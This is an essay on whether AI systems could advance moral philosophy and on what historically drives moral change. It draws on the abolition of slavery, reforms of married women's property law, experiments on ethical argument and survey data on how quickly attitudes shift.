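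Philosophers who use AI seem happiest using it to search and organise what others have written. A participant in Meng and colleagues' study used it to sort through definitions of the sublime, which saved a lot of time, but did the analysis without it. One philosopher recommends AI to colleagues for finding new sources and checking a draft against them, but not for summaries or for writing the paper. Agents that carry out long tasks have also become more useful. *Coding Agents for Philosophers, New Journal, Weekly Updates* reports that results were unreliable at first, but that everything began to work with Gemini 3 Pro and especially Claude Opus 4.5.

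These reports show that AI saves time, but they don't show how accurate or complete its surveys are. Researchers could test this by asking a model and an expert to survey the same debate, then counting the important papers each missed. They would also need to check that every cited source exists, because models sometimes make them up.

Testing whether AI can judge which premise to give up is much harder, because a test would need an answer key and philosophers don't agree on the answers. Cooper and colleagues avoided this problem by having people score objections instead of conclusions. Strohmaier hopes that AI can still help by putting published theories into formal languages, searching for counterexamples and exploring thousands of ways to combine people's judgements. He expects more spending on computing to produce better results, because there is always another counterexample to consider.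 His view is close to the labour diagnosis, but the fields he finds most promising are decision theory and formal parts of metaphysics and epistemology, where philosophers already use a lot of mathematics.

There is also little sign that AI can propose useful new concepts. Parfit's distinction between valuing equality and giving priority to the worst off changed how philosophers discussed equality. A model would show similar ability if it drew a distinction that people on both sides of a debate began to use. Strohmaier finds that models struggle to produce new insights and tend to dwell on minor technical points, though developers have not specialised them for philosophical originality. In 2025, GPT-4.5 and the professors both received their lowest marks for originality.

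### Two plans for improving AI philosophy without an answer key

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that people could, in principle, build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and he describes two ways to try.

He calls the first the escalating ladder. Philosophers would mark AI systems on how well they reason, whether or not the philosophers agreed with the conclusions. Developers would adjust the systems to earn higher marks until they were somewhat better than the philosophers. Those systems would then mark the next generation, which would mark the one after that. The plan depends on each generation being able to recognise better philosophy than it can produce.

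Mistakes in marking could pass from one generation of models to the next. If Claude Opus 4 had marked its successors' work, it would have rewarded the bad objection about Aunt Dahlia, and they might have learned to reward it too. Forethought's podcast raises the related danger that people would select against moral conclusions that seemed weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. For example, markers in 1700 could easily have marked down an argument that women should vote.

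Better reasoning might also fail to lead to a single answer. Bentham's Bulldog recognises that the ideal Kantian may be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, in which case the ladder could produce ever more skilful versions of both. He replies that people who know enough biology can see that the theory of evolution is true, and people who are good enough at philosophy may likewise see that some moral theory is true. But biologists also have fossils and DNA, and nobody knows whether skill in reasoning would be enough without that kind of evidence.

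The second is Carl Shulman's plan to train systems that reason in different ways, then trust the ones that do best on questions whose answers can be checked. People could combine the answers of several successful systems to reduce the effect of any one system's quirks.

The main objection is that ethics may require a different way of reasoning from science. A system that strongly prefers simple theories might make the best scientific predictions, but also favour simple utilitarianism and approve of a surgeon killing one patient to save five. Its predictions would show that simple theories work well in science, but moral truth could be more complicated. Two systems could also make equally good predictions while having different moral intuitions, and testing their predictions would give no reason to prefer either. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that very capable systems would have better intuitions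 than people, partly because they would be less likely to neglect the scale of a problem.

The results from Cooper and colleagues give some support to both sides. More capable models were generally better at ranking philosophical objections, so general ability seems to help. But extra reasoning made little difference. Developers probably train this reasoning mostly on problems with checkable answers, and Shulman's plan depends on skills carrying over from such problems.

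### What high ratings would show

Even consistently high ratings would not show that an AI system's conclusions were correct. If a model can write equally well-rated papers for and against Singer's rescue principle, a high rating for the paper in favour is just as likely whether the principle is true or false. Someone who gave the principle a 40 percent chance of being true should still give it 40 percent after seeing the rating. If the high rating were somewhat more likely when the principle was true, say 80 percent likely if true and 60 percent if false, the chance would rise only to about 47 percent.

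Ratings from the general public are even less informative. In 2025, Dillion and co-authors found that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly higher than advice from the expert who writes the *New York Times* ethics column, including for correctness. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in academic research, also mentions that laypeople found GPT-4's ethical advice highly trustworthy. But most readers cannot independently check whether moral advice is right, and it may seem more reliable when the writing is clear and considerate.

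An AI system can evidently imitate a philosopher's style without matching their ability. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) discusses early work in which GPT-3, a much weaker reasoner than current models, imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts could tell its answers from Dennett's more often than chance, but less often than expected.

High ratings would be more informative if markers had to identify specific mistakes. The objection about Aunt Dahlia fails for a reason that moral realists and anti-realists can both accept. A system that reliably found such failures could remove many bad arguments from a debate, even if it had no special ability to choose between the remaining theories.

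Readers also use an author's identity to decide which arguments deserve their limited time. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) reports Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that when a human expert writes a paper, that is some evidence that its view is worth considering. One commenter questioned his claim that experts think better than language models. If models come to think better than experts, a model's support for a view could also be a reason to consider it, but readers would first need evidence that the model had good judgement.

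## Whether past moral change came from argument or from social and material conditions

Even if AI systems wrote moral arguments that philosophers rightly trusted, society might change very little as a result. On the strong version of the slow-uptake explanation, a lack of arguments has rarely delayed large moral changes. People knew the main objections to slavery, duelling and the subjection of wives long before these practices ended, and the practices ended when wealth, power or politics shifted. If so, more philosophy would add to a stock of arguments that people mostly ignore.

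The cause of past moral change matters even to someone who only wants to know which moral claims are true. If prosperity or political struggle produced the wide agreement that all people are equal, that agreement is a poor example of what careful thinking can achieve. Changes in practice may also provide evidence that argument lacks. For example, people could only guess how freed slaves would live and work until emancipation allowed them to find out.

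### Why Britain turned against slavery

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free about 800,000 people in the colonies. The arguments against slavery were much older. In 1688, four Quakers in Pennsylvania protested against it by appealing to the golden rule, and the Puritan Samuel Sewall published a tract against it in 1700. But Cambridge Papers' *The abolition of the slave trade* notes that most Christians of the period accepted slavery as a fact of life. The preacher George Whitefield deplored the cruelty of American slave owners while owning more than fifty slaves.

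In 1944, the historian Eric Williams gave an economic explanation for the delay. He argued that slavery had helped to pay for British industry, but that Parliament acted only once the sugar colonies were in decline and abolition suited the new industrial economy.

In 1977, Seymour Drescher used trade figures to argue that the slave economy was thriving. Kaufmann and Pape (1999) draw on his work in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* and regard the claim that it was declining as discredited. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–1806. Both shares were rising. By 1850, after slavery had ended in the British colonies but not in Cuba or Brazil, Britain's share of sugar production had fallen to 15 percent.

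Britain also spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave ships. About 5,000 British people died, many of them sailors who caught diseases off West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that abolition and this campaign together cost 1.78 percent of national income a year, although the separate losses they list add up to 1.95 percent. For comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 percent of national product between 1975 and 1996.

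Most of the estimated cost is business that Britain gave up, and that figure depends on guesses about how trade would otherwise have grown. Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts cost only 0.05 percent of national income, and compensation to slave owners another 0.09 percent. But even if the total is much too high, Williams's explanation holds only if abolition was profitable, and Kaufmann and Pape found no noticeable material benefit. Many supporters knew they would lose money. In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade while saying they expected to sell less to Africa. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of later votes on whether to end the patrols, which found that ideology was the main influence on support for the patrols.

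Evidence that profit did not drive abolition does not show that argument did. According to Kaufmann and Pape, most Britons had long thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but hardly anyone campaigned against it before the 1780s. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, thinks this gap between belief and action is normal. He compares it to people eating meat today even though, he thinks, they know it is cruel.

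Brown attributes the timing to the political crisis over America. Slavery had benefited nearly everyone in the empire except the slaves, so few people with power wanted to discuss it. When the colonists and the British government fell out in the 1770s, American patriots found it useful to blame British merchants for slavery, and the British found it useful to blame American planters. Brown claims only that the Revolution created conditions in which an antislavery movement could form, not that it caused the movement.

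Arguments had more influence among the Quakers. Many of them owned slaves, but they also opposed violence and were uneasy about wealth, and stricter members argued that a slaveholder could not live by these values. A Quaker could hardly reject the premise that all violence is wrong and remain a Quaker, though an outsider easily could. The premise was close to what Chalmers calls a consensus premise, though only within one small community. Even there, the main Quaker body in Pennsylvania did not forbid its members to own slaves until 1776, 88 years after the first protest.

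Thomas Clarkson, who became the British movement's chief organiser, came to the cause through an essay competition. In 1785, Cambridge University offered a prize for a Latin essay on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. Clarkson entered to win the prize, but reading the Quaker writer Anthony Benezet for his essay helped convince him that somebody had to end the trade. Brown considers him the most important person in the English movement. He also thinks Clarkson wanted to make a name for himself, and that almost every abolitionist had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much as abolition. The arguments are still relevant despite such motives, since Clarkson could have pursued fame in many other ways.

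The campaigners still needed allies in Parliament. Kaufmann and Pape trace most of their support to Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as part of a corrupt order that included the aristocracy and the established Church. The three largest of these groups made up only about 3.5 percent of adults in 1807. They succeeded because the main parties were closely matched. Tory leaders accepted abolition in 1807 partly to improve their reputation, and in 1832 these Protestants helped the Whigs win and could demand emancipation in return.

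Industry mattered too, though not quite as Williams thought. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) analysed about 12,000 petitions against slavery and the slave trade. Parishes with coal deposits or the sites of medieval water mills, where industry was likely to develop, sent more petitions as industry grew. In the Parliament that debated emancipation, 30 percent of members with merchant interests had links to slave ownership, as did 15 percent of those from the gentry, 7 percent of those with noble titles, and only one manufacturer. Manufacturers were also more likely than other members to speak in terms of fairness and harm, even when the subject was not slavery.

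Figueroa and Fouka conclude that manufacturers held values opposed to slavery and had little to lose by acting on them. They found no evidence that a wish for freer trade explained the votes. Industrial growth therefore seems to have helped abolition more by giving influence to people who already disliked slavery than by making slavery unprofitable.

Enslaved people had resisted all along. In December 1831, tens of thousands of them rose up in Jamaica, and the authorities executed more than 300 people afterwards. The revolt and its brutal suppression made gradual reform look unworkable, and Parliament passed the emancipation act less than two years later. But Parliament had also reformed its own elections in 1832, so the two influences are hard to separate. Revolts could also delay abolition. After the 1791 uprising in what is now Haiti, and with revolution in France, opponents could present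 abolition as a threat to public order.

The history of British abolition counts against any explanation that relies only on profit or only on reasoning. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 although no economic interest required it, and the campaign that began in 1787 did not need a new moral argument. Most of the delay came after people had accepted that slavery was wrong, so more arguments for that conclusion would probably have made little difference.

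### General theories of moral change

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses abolition to argue that people learn about morality largely by acting. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes moral inquiry as a search for principles that everyone could accept together. Philosophers can't complete this search alone, because they are an unrepresentative group and can't know in advance what other people could live with. Thinking about imaginary cases helps a little, but people often regret real decisions they considered carefully, so she thinks their judgements about cases they will never face deserve even less trust.

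Anderson's example of a thinker misled by bias is the Marquis de Condorcet, who held that both women and slaves were being denied their rights. He wanted women to have equal rights immediately, but proposed a plan under which most slaves would wait decades for freedom. Anderson thinks he was biased in favour of people like himself. More thought might have exposed the inconsistency, but talking with an enslaved person would have too.

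Anderson argues that resistance gave people evidence they could not get from debate. A steady stream of slaves escaped to the north, while no such stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved, which undermined slaveholders' claim that their slaves were better off than northern wage workers. She calls the emancipation that followed an experiment in living, in which people adopt new rules and see whether they can live with them. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery. In all three, freed people contested their terms of work and gained more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for.

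In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes judging a moral change by the process that produced it. If people changed their rules after reducing bias or trying out alternatives, we have a reason to think the new rules are better, much as doctors trust a drug more after a blinded trial. This method avoids assuming from the start that our present values are correct.

However, people can't interpret these experiments without a moral premise about whose objections are reasonable. Slaveholders also refused to accept a change in the rules, and in the American South they went to war over it. Anyone who counts the slaves' refusal as evidence against slavery, but not the owners' refusal as evidence against abolition, relies on such a premise, and the owners would have denied it. Anderson's approach also works less well for animals and future generations, who can't organise a protest,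 although people campaigning on animals' behalf have won laws to protect them.

Philip Kitcher, another philosopher influenced by pragmatism, treats ethics as a social technology. He thinks early humans invented moral rules because they lived in small groups and were not kind enough to one another to keep the peace without them. On his view, moral progress means solving such problems better, just as medical progress means curing more people. There need not be a moral truth to discover. More thinking can suggest better rules, but they succeed only if the people living under them can make them work.

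According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Kwame Anthony Appiah claims in *The Honor Code* that a sudden change in what people considered honourable explains the fairly rapid end of duelling in Britain, footbinding in China and slavery in the British Empire. Arguments against duelling were familiar while gentlemen were still fighting duels, but a man who agreed with them might still fight because refusing would disgrace him. He no longer had this reason once duelling made a man look ridiculous.

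Honour explains how people can quickly abandon a practice they have long known to be wrong. It explains less well why codes of honour came to condemn the practice. Slaveholders had a code of honour too, so something else has to explain why the abolitionists' version won.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell emphasise material security. They think human moral psychology adapts to its surroundings, so people tend to favour their own group when disease, hostile neighbours and scarcity threaten them, and are more able to care about strangers when life is safer. This fits the support for abolition among Britain's rising middle classes. But security may make wider sympathy possible without being enough to produce it, since Dutch merchants were prosperous too, and the Netherlands kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

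Singer and Huemer give reasoning the largest role. Singer compares it to an escalator that may carry people further than they meant to go. Someone who has to justify their conduct to a group needs reasons that apply to everyone in it, not just "because it benefits me". It is then hard to explain why the same reasons should not apply to outsiders. Huemer points to a long trend across many societies away from slavery, torture and conquest and towards equal rights. He thinks the best explanation is that people are gradually recognising moral truths.

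One difficulty for Singer is that people can also restore consistency by shrinking the circle of moral concern. Defenders of slavery could accept that all equals deserve liberty and deny that Africans were their equals. Huemer's argument is strongest if different societies reached the same view separately, but Brown argues that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, and that without British pressure slavery might have lasted well into the twentieth century. Haiti is a clear exception, because slaves there freed themselves before Britain acted, and several northern American states also acted early. Still, British warships influenced enough governments that worldwide agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if each country had decided independently.

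### Married women's rights

Changing economic interests may explain some moral reforms better than they explain abolition. English law once gave a husband ownership of his wife's earnings and most of her movable property. Parliament changed this in 1870 and more thoroughly in 1882, when only men could vote in national elections. Many American states passed similar laws in the nineteenth century, also before women could vote. The economists Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt asked in 2009 why men would vote to give up this power.

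In Doepke and Tertilt's model, a man benefits from having power over his own wife but loses when other men have power over his daughters. He also cares about his grandchildren. Doepke and Tertilt assume that mothers put more weight than fathers on their children's welfare, so children get more education when wives have more say. As technology makes education more valuable, a man's descendants lose more when wives have little say.

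Suppose the old law gives a man power over his wife, which he values at 10 units, but also denies his daughters rights, which he counts as a loss of 6. If his grandchildren's poorer schooling adds a loss of 1, his total loss is 7 and he prefers the old law. If economic change raises the schooling loss to 5, his total loss is 11 and he prefers reform. He needs a law that binds all men, because giving up power over his own wife would not protect his daughters from their husbands.

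English law did not change until 78 years after Mary Wollstonecraft argued for women's rights in 1792. The model explains this delay, which a purely moral account leaves puzzling, by the large rise in the value of education. But it shows only that self-interested men could have supported reform, not that self-interest was why they did. John Stuart Mill published *The Subjection of Women* in 1869, a year before the first act, and women had been petitioning Parliament since the 1850s. Campaigners may also have made fathers notice what the old law meant for their daughters.

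### Experiments on ethical argument

Researchers can test whether an argument changes what people do, although they can't test what would have happened in the 1780s without Clarkson. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) studied four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half of the discussion groups read an essay by James Rachels against eating factory-farmed meat and debated it for 50 minutes. The others read and debated an article by Singer on charity. The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts for food that 495 of the students had bought on campus.

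Beforehand, Singer and Cokelet expected the first group to buy much less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because ethicists condemn eating meat far more often than other professors do but report eating it about as often.

Singer and Cokelet were closer to the truth. The students who had studied meat ethics bought about an eighth less meat, and 43 percent of them agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the others. A second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), found a slightly larger fall in meat purchases. It also summarises an experiment by Jalil and co-authors, in which economics students heard about the effects of meat on health and the climate.

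| Students | Share of purchases with meat, before and after | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy courses, first study | 52%, then 45% | 52% both times |
| Philosophy courses, second study | 51%, then 42% | No change |
| Economics courses | 58%, then 54% | About 65–67% throughout |

The philosophy figures cover purchases of at least $4.99, which leaves out most snacks.

It is less clear that the argument itself caused the change. In the first study, vegetarians led all the discussions about meat, and many students watched an optional film with footage from factory farms. The share who condemned factory-farmed meat ranged from 27 to 59 percent depending on who taught them. The second study used instructors with varied diets and showed the film to only half the groups. The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions, though it may have reduced their meat purchases further.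 The essay and discussion therefore seem able to change opinions without graphic images. However, when the first research team gave students vouchers for a campus restaurant, only 10 percent in each group chose a meal without meat.

It is also uncertain how long such effects last. The economics students had returned to roughly their old habits by the end of the year. But over three years and more than 100,000 meals, students who had received this kind of information chose meat 5.6 percentage points less often, with no sign of reversal.

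Results across the whole field are weaker. Seth Ariel Green and colleagues, in *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, combined 41 randomised studies that measured what people ate, most of which tested persuasion. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations. If meat consumption followed a bell curve, a typical treated person would eat less meat than about 53 percent of untreated people, compared with 50 percent if the treatment had no effect. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, criticises how the researchers handled missing data and says they guessed many effect sizes, so the exact figure is uncertain.

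Experiments on charitable giving have produced similar results. *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020) found that a version of Singer's drowning child argument raised donations. Its effect did not differ significantly from that of an emotional appeal with a picture of a child. In five other experiments that Schwitzgebel describes on his blog, The Splintered Mind (2022), moving stories consistently raised donations, while philosophical arguments had weaker effects that the researchers could not always detect.

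Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman also held a contest for the most persuasive argument. Lindauer and Singer won by writing that $25 can save a child in a poor country from going blind, then asking readers what they would pay to save their own child's sight (The Splintered Mind, 2024). *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports experiments in which people who read one of five promising arguments gave about $1 more of a possible $10 bonus than people who read an unrelated text.

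The researchers then tested all 90 entries on 8,982 people. Arguments worked better when they mentioned children, described specific effects of a donation, or stressed that a small sum could do a lot of good. Answering objections and pointing out that all people are equal, which philosophers spend much of their time doing, mattered less. Readers were not simply responding to emotion, since what a donation achieves is relevant to whether they should give. But the qualities that make an argument better philosophy may have little overlap with those that make it more persuasive.

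None of these experiments required a new argument. Rachels's essay was more than a decade old, and Singer's case dates from 1972. People changed their behaviour because they were shown an existing argument, which suggests that a lack of readers limits moral change more than a lack of philosophers does. The experiments also tested arguments about conduct that individuals can easily change. A student can choose the bean burrito at lunch, whereas a sugar planter who became convinced that slavery was wrong stood to lose a fortune.

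### Content and timing

The evidence fits the view that arguments supply much of the content of moral change and social conditions largely determine its timing. The American crisis explains why slavery became a political issue when it did, but not why campaigners demanded abolition instead of better treatment for slaves. Quaker and Enlightenment arguments help to explain that demand, but they had existed for too long to explain the timing.

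If this is right, extra philosophical work could be valuable even when nobody acts on it for decades, because reformers will use whatever arguments exist when their chance comes. But conditions also influence the content of reforms. When Parliament abolished slavery, it paid £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the slaves, and it is hard to believe that it did so because of the better argument.

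Historians could separate the influence of argument from that of social and material conditions by finding places that arguments reached for reasons unrelated to local conditions. Clarkson, for example, toured the country to gather evidence and support. If towns on his route petitioned no more than similar towns he did not visit, that would favour the view that conditions were the main cause. Historians could also study reversals. On Buchanan and Powell's account, concern for outsiders should shrink when people become less secure, but if reasoning produced that concern, more of it should survive.

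The most useful experiment for assessing the labour diagnosis would compare sound arguments with flawed ones that are equally vivid, easy to read and emotionally appealing. If the flawed arguments changed readers' behaviour just as much, better philosophy would have no advantage over worse philosophy outside the profession. Even a small advantage for the sound arguments could add up over many readers and years.

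## How fast people take up moral ideas

Even a sound, well-written moral argument takes time to change what people believe and do. People have to read it and understand it well enough to see where it might fail. Critics raise objections, and someone answers them. Teachers add the idea to their courses, and people who accept it try to live by it, which can reveal unforeseen problems.

These steps can overlap a little, since a lecturer can teach an argument while critics are still attacking it. But people have to understand an argument before they can usefully criticise it, and a rule has to be followed before anyone can learn how it works in practice. Even if a thousand families adopted a new rule about raising children in the same year, it would take about twenty years to see what kind of adults the children became.

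### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of limit. In 1967, Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as far as the other parts allow. If a fraction p of the total time goes on work that becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a moral idea takes 50 years to get from somebody's first thoughts to wide acceptance, and thinking takes up 40 of those years. If AI does the thinking a hundred times faster, that part takes 0.4 years. The other steps still take 10 years, so the whole process takes 10.4 years and is about 4.8 times faster. If thinking takes up only 25 of the 50 years, the same speedup cuts the total to 25.25 years, which is about twice as fast.

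Beyond this point, faster thinking helps very little. In the first example, a thousandfold speed-up would raise the factor only from 4.8 to 5.0, while halving the other 10 years would raise it to 9.3.

Nobody has measured how much of the time it takes to develop a moral idea and get it accepted is spent on thinking, and the share probably varies a lot. When Ng proved his theorem about populations, specialists could check it quickly, so most of the work was in finding it. With slavery and married women's rights, most of the delay came after people had heard the main arguments. If thinking took up 20 percent of the time in such a case, doing it a hundred times faster would make the whole process only about 1.25 times as fast.

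The formula describes a single idea. AI systems could work on a hundred moral questions at once, so more ideas might reach the public each decade even if each took nearly as long as before to get there. That would help only if people had time to consider them all.

### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck thought that opponents of a new scientific truth are rarely converted, and that it wins because they eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If moral ideas spread this way, their speed depends on how quickly a profession replaces its members. Suppose philosophers' careers last 40 years, so that 2.5 percent of them retire each year. If 70 percent of newcomers hold a view that only 30 percent of those retiring hold, and nobody changes their mind, support rises by 0.025 × (70 − 30) = 1 percentage point a year. It would take 40 years to go from 30 to 70 percent. A better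 argument might win over more of the newcomers, but it would not change how quickly philosophers retire.

Researchers who tested Planck's claim on scientific revolutions found little evidence that established scientists accept new theories more slowly than novices do. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested it on ordinary research instead. Of 12,935 leading life scientists, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. The study used the wording and keywords of papers to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these 452 had worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. The two groups of subfields had followed similar paths before the deaths, so the deaths probably caused the later differences.

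After a leading scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Within five years, the increase had made up for the decline. The increase was concentrated in influential work, with papers among the most-cited 1 percent rising by about 38 percent and no clear change in the least-cited quarter.

Most of the new work came from scientists who had not been active in the subfield before, many of them not young. Few of the scientists who died could have kept these outsiders out, since only three had recently served on grant panels and three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. The new papers drew on more recent research but did not usually overturn accepted views in the subfield.

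These results support Planck's idea that deaths make room for new work, but not his explanation. The economists counted publications rather than beliefs, so they can't say whether the dead scientists' allies changed their minds. They also warn against applying the results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small.

Ethics resembles mathematics in this respect. Most ethicists write alone and need no laboratory, so an outsider can enter a debate easily. Philosophers can also make a reputation by attacking someone famous, as hundreds of critics of Rawls and Singer have done. A great philosopher's presence probably discourages newcomers less than a great biologist's does. The philosopher's death may also change the field less, since a large following can remain, as Kant's has since he died in 1804.

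New arrivals may matter more than deaths. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* reports an analysis of more than 23,000 books by over 6,000 authors, in which the arrival of new authors changed literary topics about twice as much as the retirement of old ones. The same article describes a study of the board game Go, in which a popular opening move spread mainly because existing players changed their habits. Go players have a reason to learn because bad strategies lose games. Moral philosophers get no such feedback, which suggests that ethics depends more on new arrivals than Go does.

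### How often adults change their minds

Sociologists have studied the same issue among the general public. They distinguish change within individuals from cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place.

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, its interviewers questioned several groups of people three times each. People may change an answer because of a passing mood or a misread question, so Kiley and Vaisey checked whether those who gave a different answer at the second interview kept it at the third. If their underlying views were settled, only about half should have kept it.

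One question was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews, and 147 of these kept the new answer. About 129 would have done so by chance, so Kiley and Vaisey found evidence of lasting change in about 18 people, or less than 1 percent of the sample. A more generous calculation, which assumes that everyone who really changed kept the new answer and the rest split evenly, gives 37 people, still under 2 percent.

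Most of the 183 measures showed lasting change in less than 1 percent of people, and none showed it in more than 5 percent. The people who showed lasting change were somewhat more likely to be young. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), based on six longer-running surveys, points to growing evidence that people also change after major life transitions.

Attitudes to same-sex marriage changed much faster. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld) reports that support among Americans for a legal right to it rose from 11.6 percent in 1988 to 59.2 percent in 2016. *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006* (Baunach 2011) found that change within generations contributed more to the early part of this rise than the replacement of older generations by younger ones.

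Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, did a similar calculation over a longer period, using a related question about whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 percent in 1973 to 58.3 percent in 2018. Kranjac and Wagmiller estimated how acceptance varied with survey year and birth year, then calculated the change within generations by multiplying the yearly rise among people born at the same time by the length of the period. They calculated the effect of replacement by multiplying the difference in acceptance between successive birth years by the change in respondents' average birth year.

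| Period | Change within generations (percentage points) | Cohort replacement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| Whole period | +27.2 | +17.4 |

The figures don't add up exactly because the method approximates each trend with a straight line. The method also can't fully separate the effects of ageing from the other two. The difference is still large, since replacement alone, at 17.4 points in 45 years, would have taken about 120 years to produce the whole rise.

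Both results can be right because the two methods detect different kinds of change. Kiley and Vaisey followed individuals, but their method misses any shift that moves everyone in the same direction. If all respondents became one step more accepting between interviews, the method would show no lasting change. Baunach's method detects such shifts, but it compares different samples of people born at the same time, so it can't show which individuals changed. Kranjac and Wagmiller call attitudes to gay people an important exception to the usual pattern, and Rosenfeld also treats the speed of this change as unusual.

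Moral argument may not have caused the exception. The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes* describes a 2013 poll that asked people who had changed their minds about same-sex marriage why. About a third said they knew someone who was gay. About a quarter mentioned getting older, becoming more open or thinking about the issue more. People are not always good at explaining their own opinions, and *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (2021) notes that there is little evidence about what changed opinions on this issue. But if personal contact was the main cause, a better argument could not have replaced it. The change would have depended on gay people coming out to their relatives and colleagues, which many did only when it became safer.

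### Changes among philosophers

The PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020 suggest that philosophers rarely change their minds, although they might be expected to do so more often than the public because their job is to consider arguments. The organisers compared answers from similar groups of departments in the two years, and separately compared the answers of people who took part both times.

Their measure, called swing, adjusts for the change in the survey's form. They take the share of respondents who chose only a given position and subtract the average share for all the positions on that question. The swing is the change in this difference. In comparable departments, for example, moral realism went from 56.4 percent in 2009 to 59.9 percent in 2020, and anti-realism went from 27.7 to 25.8 percent. Realism's lead over the average of the two grew from 14.35 to 17.05 points, a swing of 2.7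 points.

| Position | Swing in comparable departments | Swing among people who answered twice |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | +2.7 | +2.2 |
| Externalism about moral motivation | +4.4 | 0.0 |
| Deontology | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Consequentialism | −0.5 | −4.0 |
| Virtue ethics | +1.9 | +4.4 |

Externalists about moral motivation think that a person can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being at all motivated to avoid it. This view gained support in the departments but not among the people who answered twice, which suggests that newcomers brought it with them. Consequentialism lost support among the people who answered twice but hardly any in the departments, perhaps because younger consequentialists replaced those who had changed their minds.

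These explanations are tentative, because only 931 people completed the first survey and 648 people from comparable departments completed the second. Changes of fewer than about four percentage points in a theory's support could easily be due to chance. Even if the largest changes were real, a theory that gained four points every eleven years would take almost 140 years to go from a quarter of the profession to three quarters.

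In the 2020 survey, the correlation between being born later and supporting veganism was 0.27, the strongest link between age and any philosophical view that the organisers reported. Age therefore accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in answers. If younger philosophers keep their views, the profession will gradually turn further against eating meat as older members retire. But some may stop supporting veganism as they age, and nobody can yet check whether they do because the 2009 survey did not ask about it.

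None of the three main normative theories is among the views most strongly linked to age, so the profession is unlikely to settle on one of them just because older philosophers retire.

### What AI could do for readers

AI could shorten some of the steps that come after a moral idea is first worked out. A personal tutor would be especially useful in ethics because people reject the same argument for different reasons. Someone who doubts that aid works needs different help with Singer's essay from someone who thinks distance matters morally. A lecturer has to cover both objections, but an AI tutor could find out which one a student holds and spend the hour on it.

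Suppose that, of the 50 years an idea takes to spread, 25 are spent on thinking, 15 on reading, criticism and teaching, and 10 on trying it out. If AI makes the thinking a hundred times faster and halves the time for reading, criticism and teaching, the idea spreads in 17.75 years. That is 2.8 times as fast as before, compared with about twice as fast if AI speeds up only the thinking.

Summaries save time too, but they can leave out what makes an argument work. A reader can learn Thomson's conclusion about the right to life in one sentence, but may not see why anyone would believe it, or how to answer an objection, without imagining waking up connected to the violinist. Private conversations with AI have a different drawback. If a thousand people each find a flaw in an argument while talking to their own tutor, and none publishes it, other readers will go on accepting the argument.

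AI also gives people more to read. In October 2026, arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before journals review them, responded to AI by capping how many papers each person can submit. arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* explains the change. The server mostly hosts mathematics, physics and computer science, but philosophy journals could face a similar problem because they depend on a limited number of people willing to review papers.

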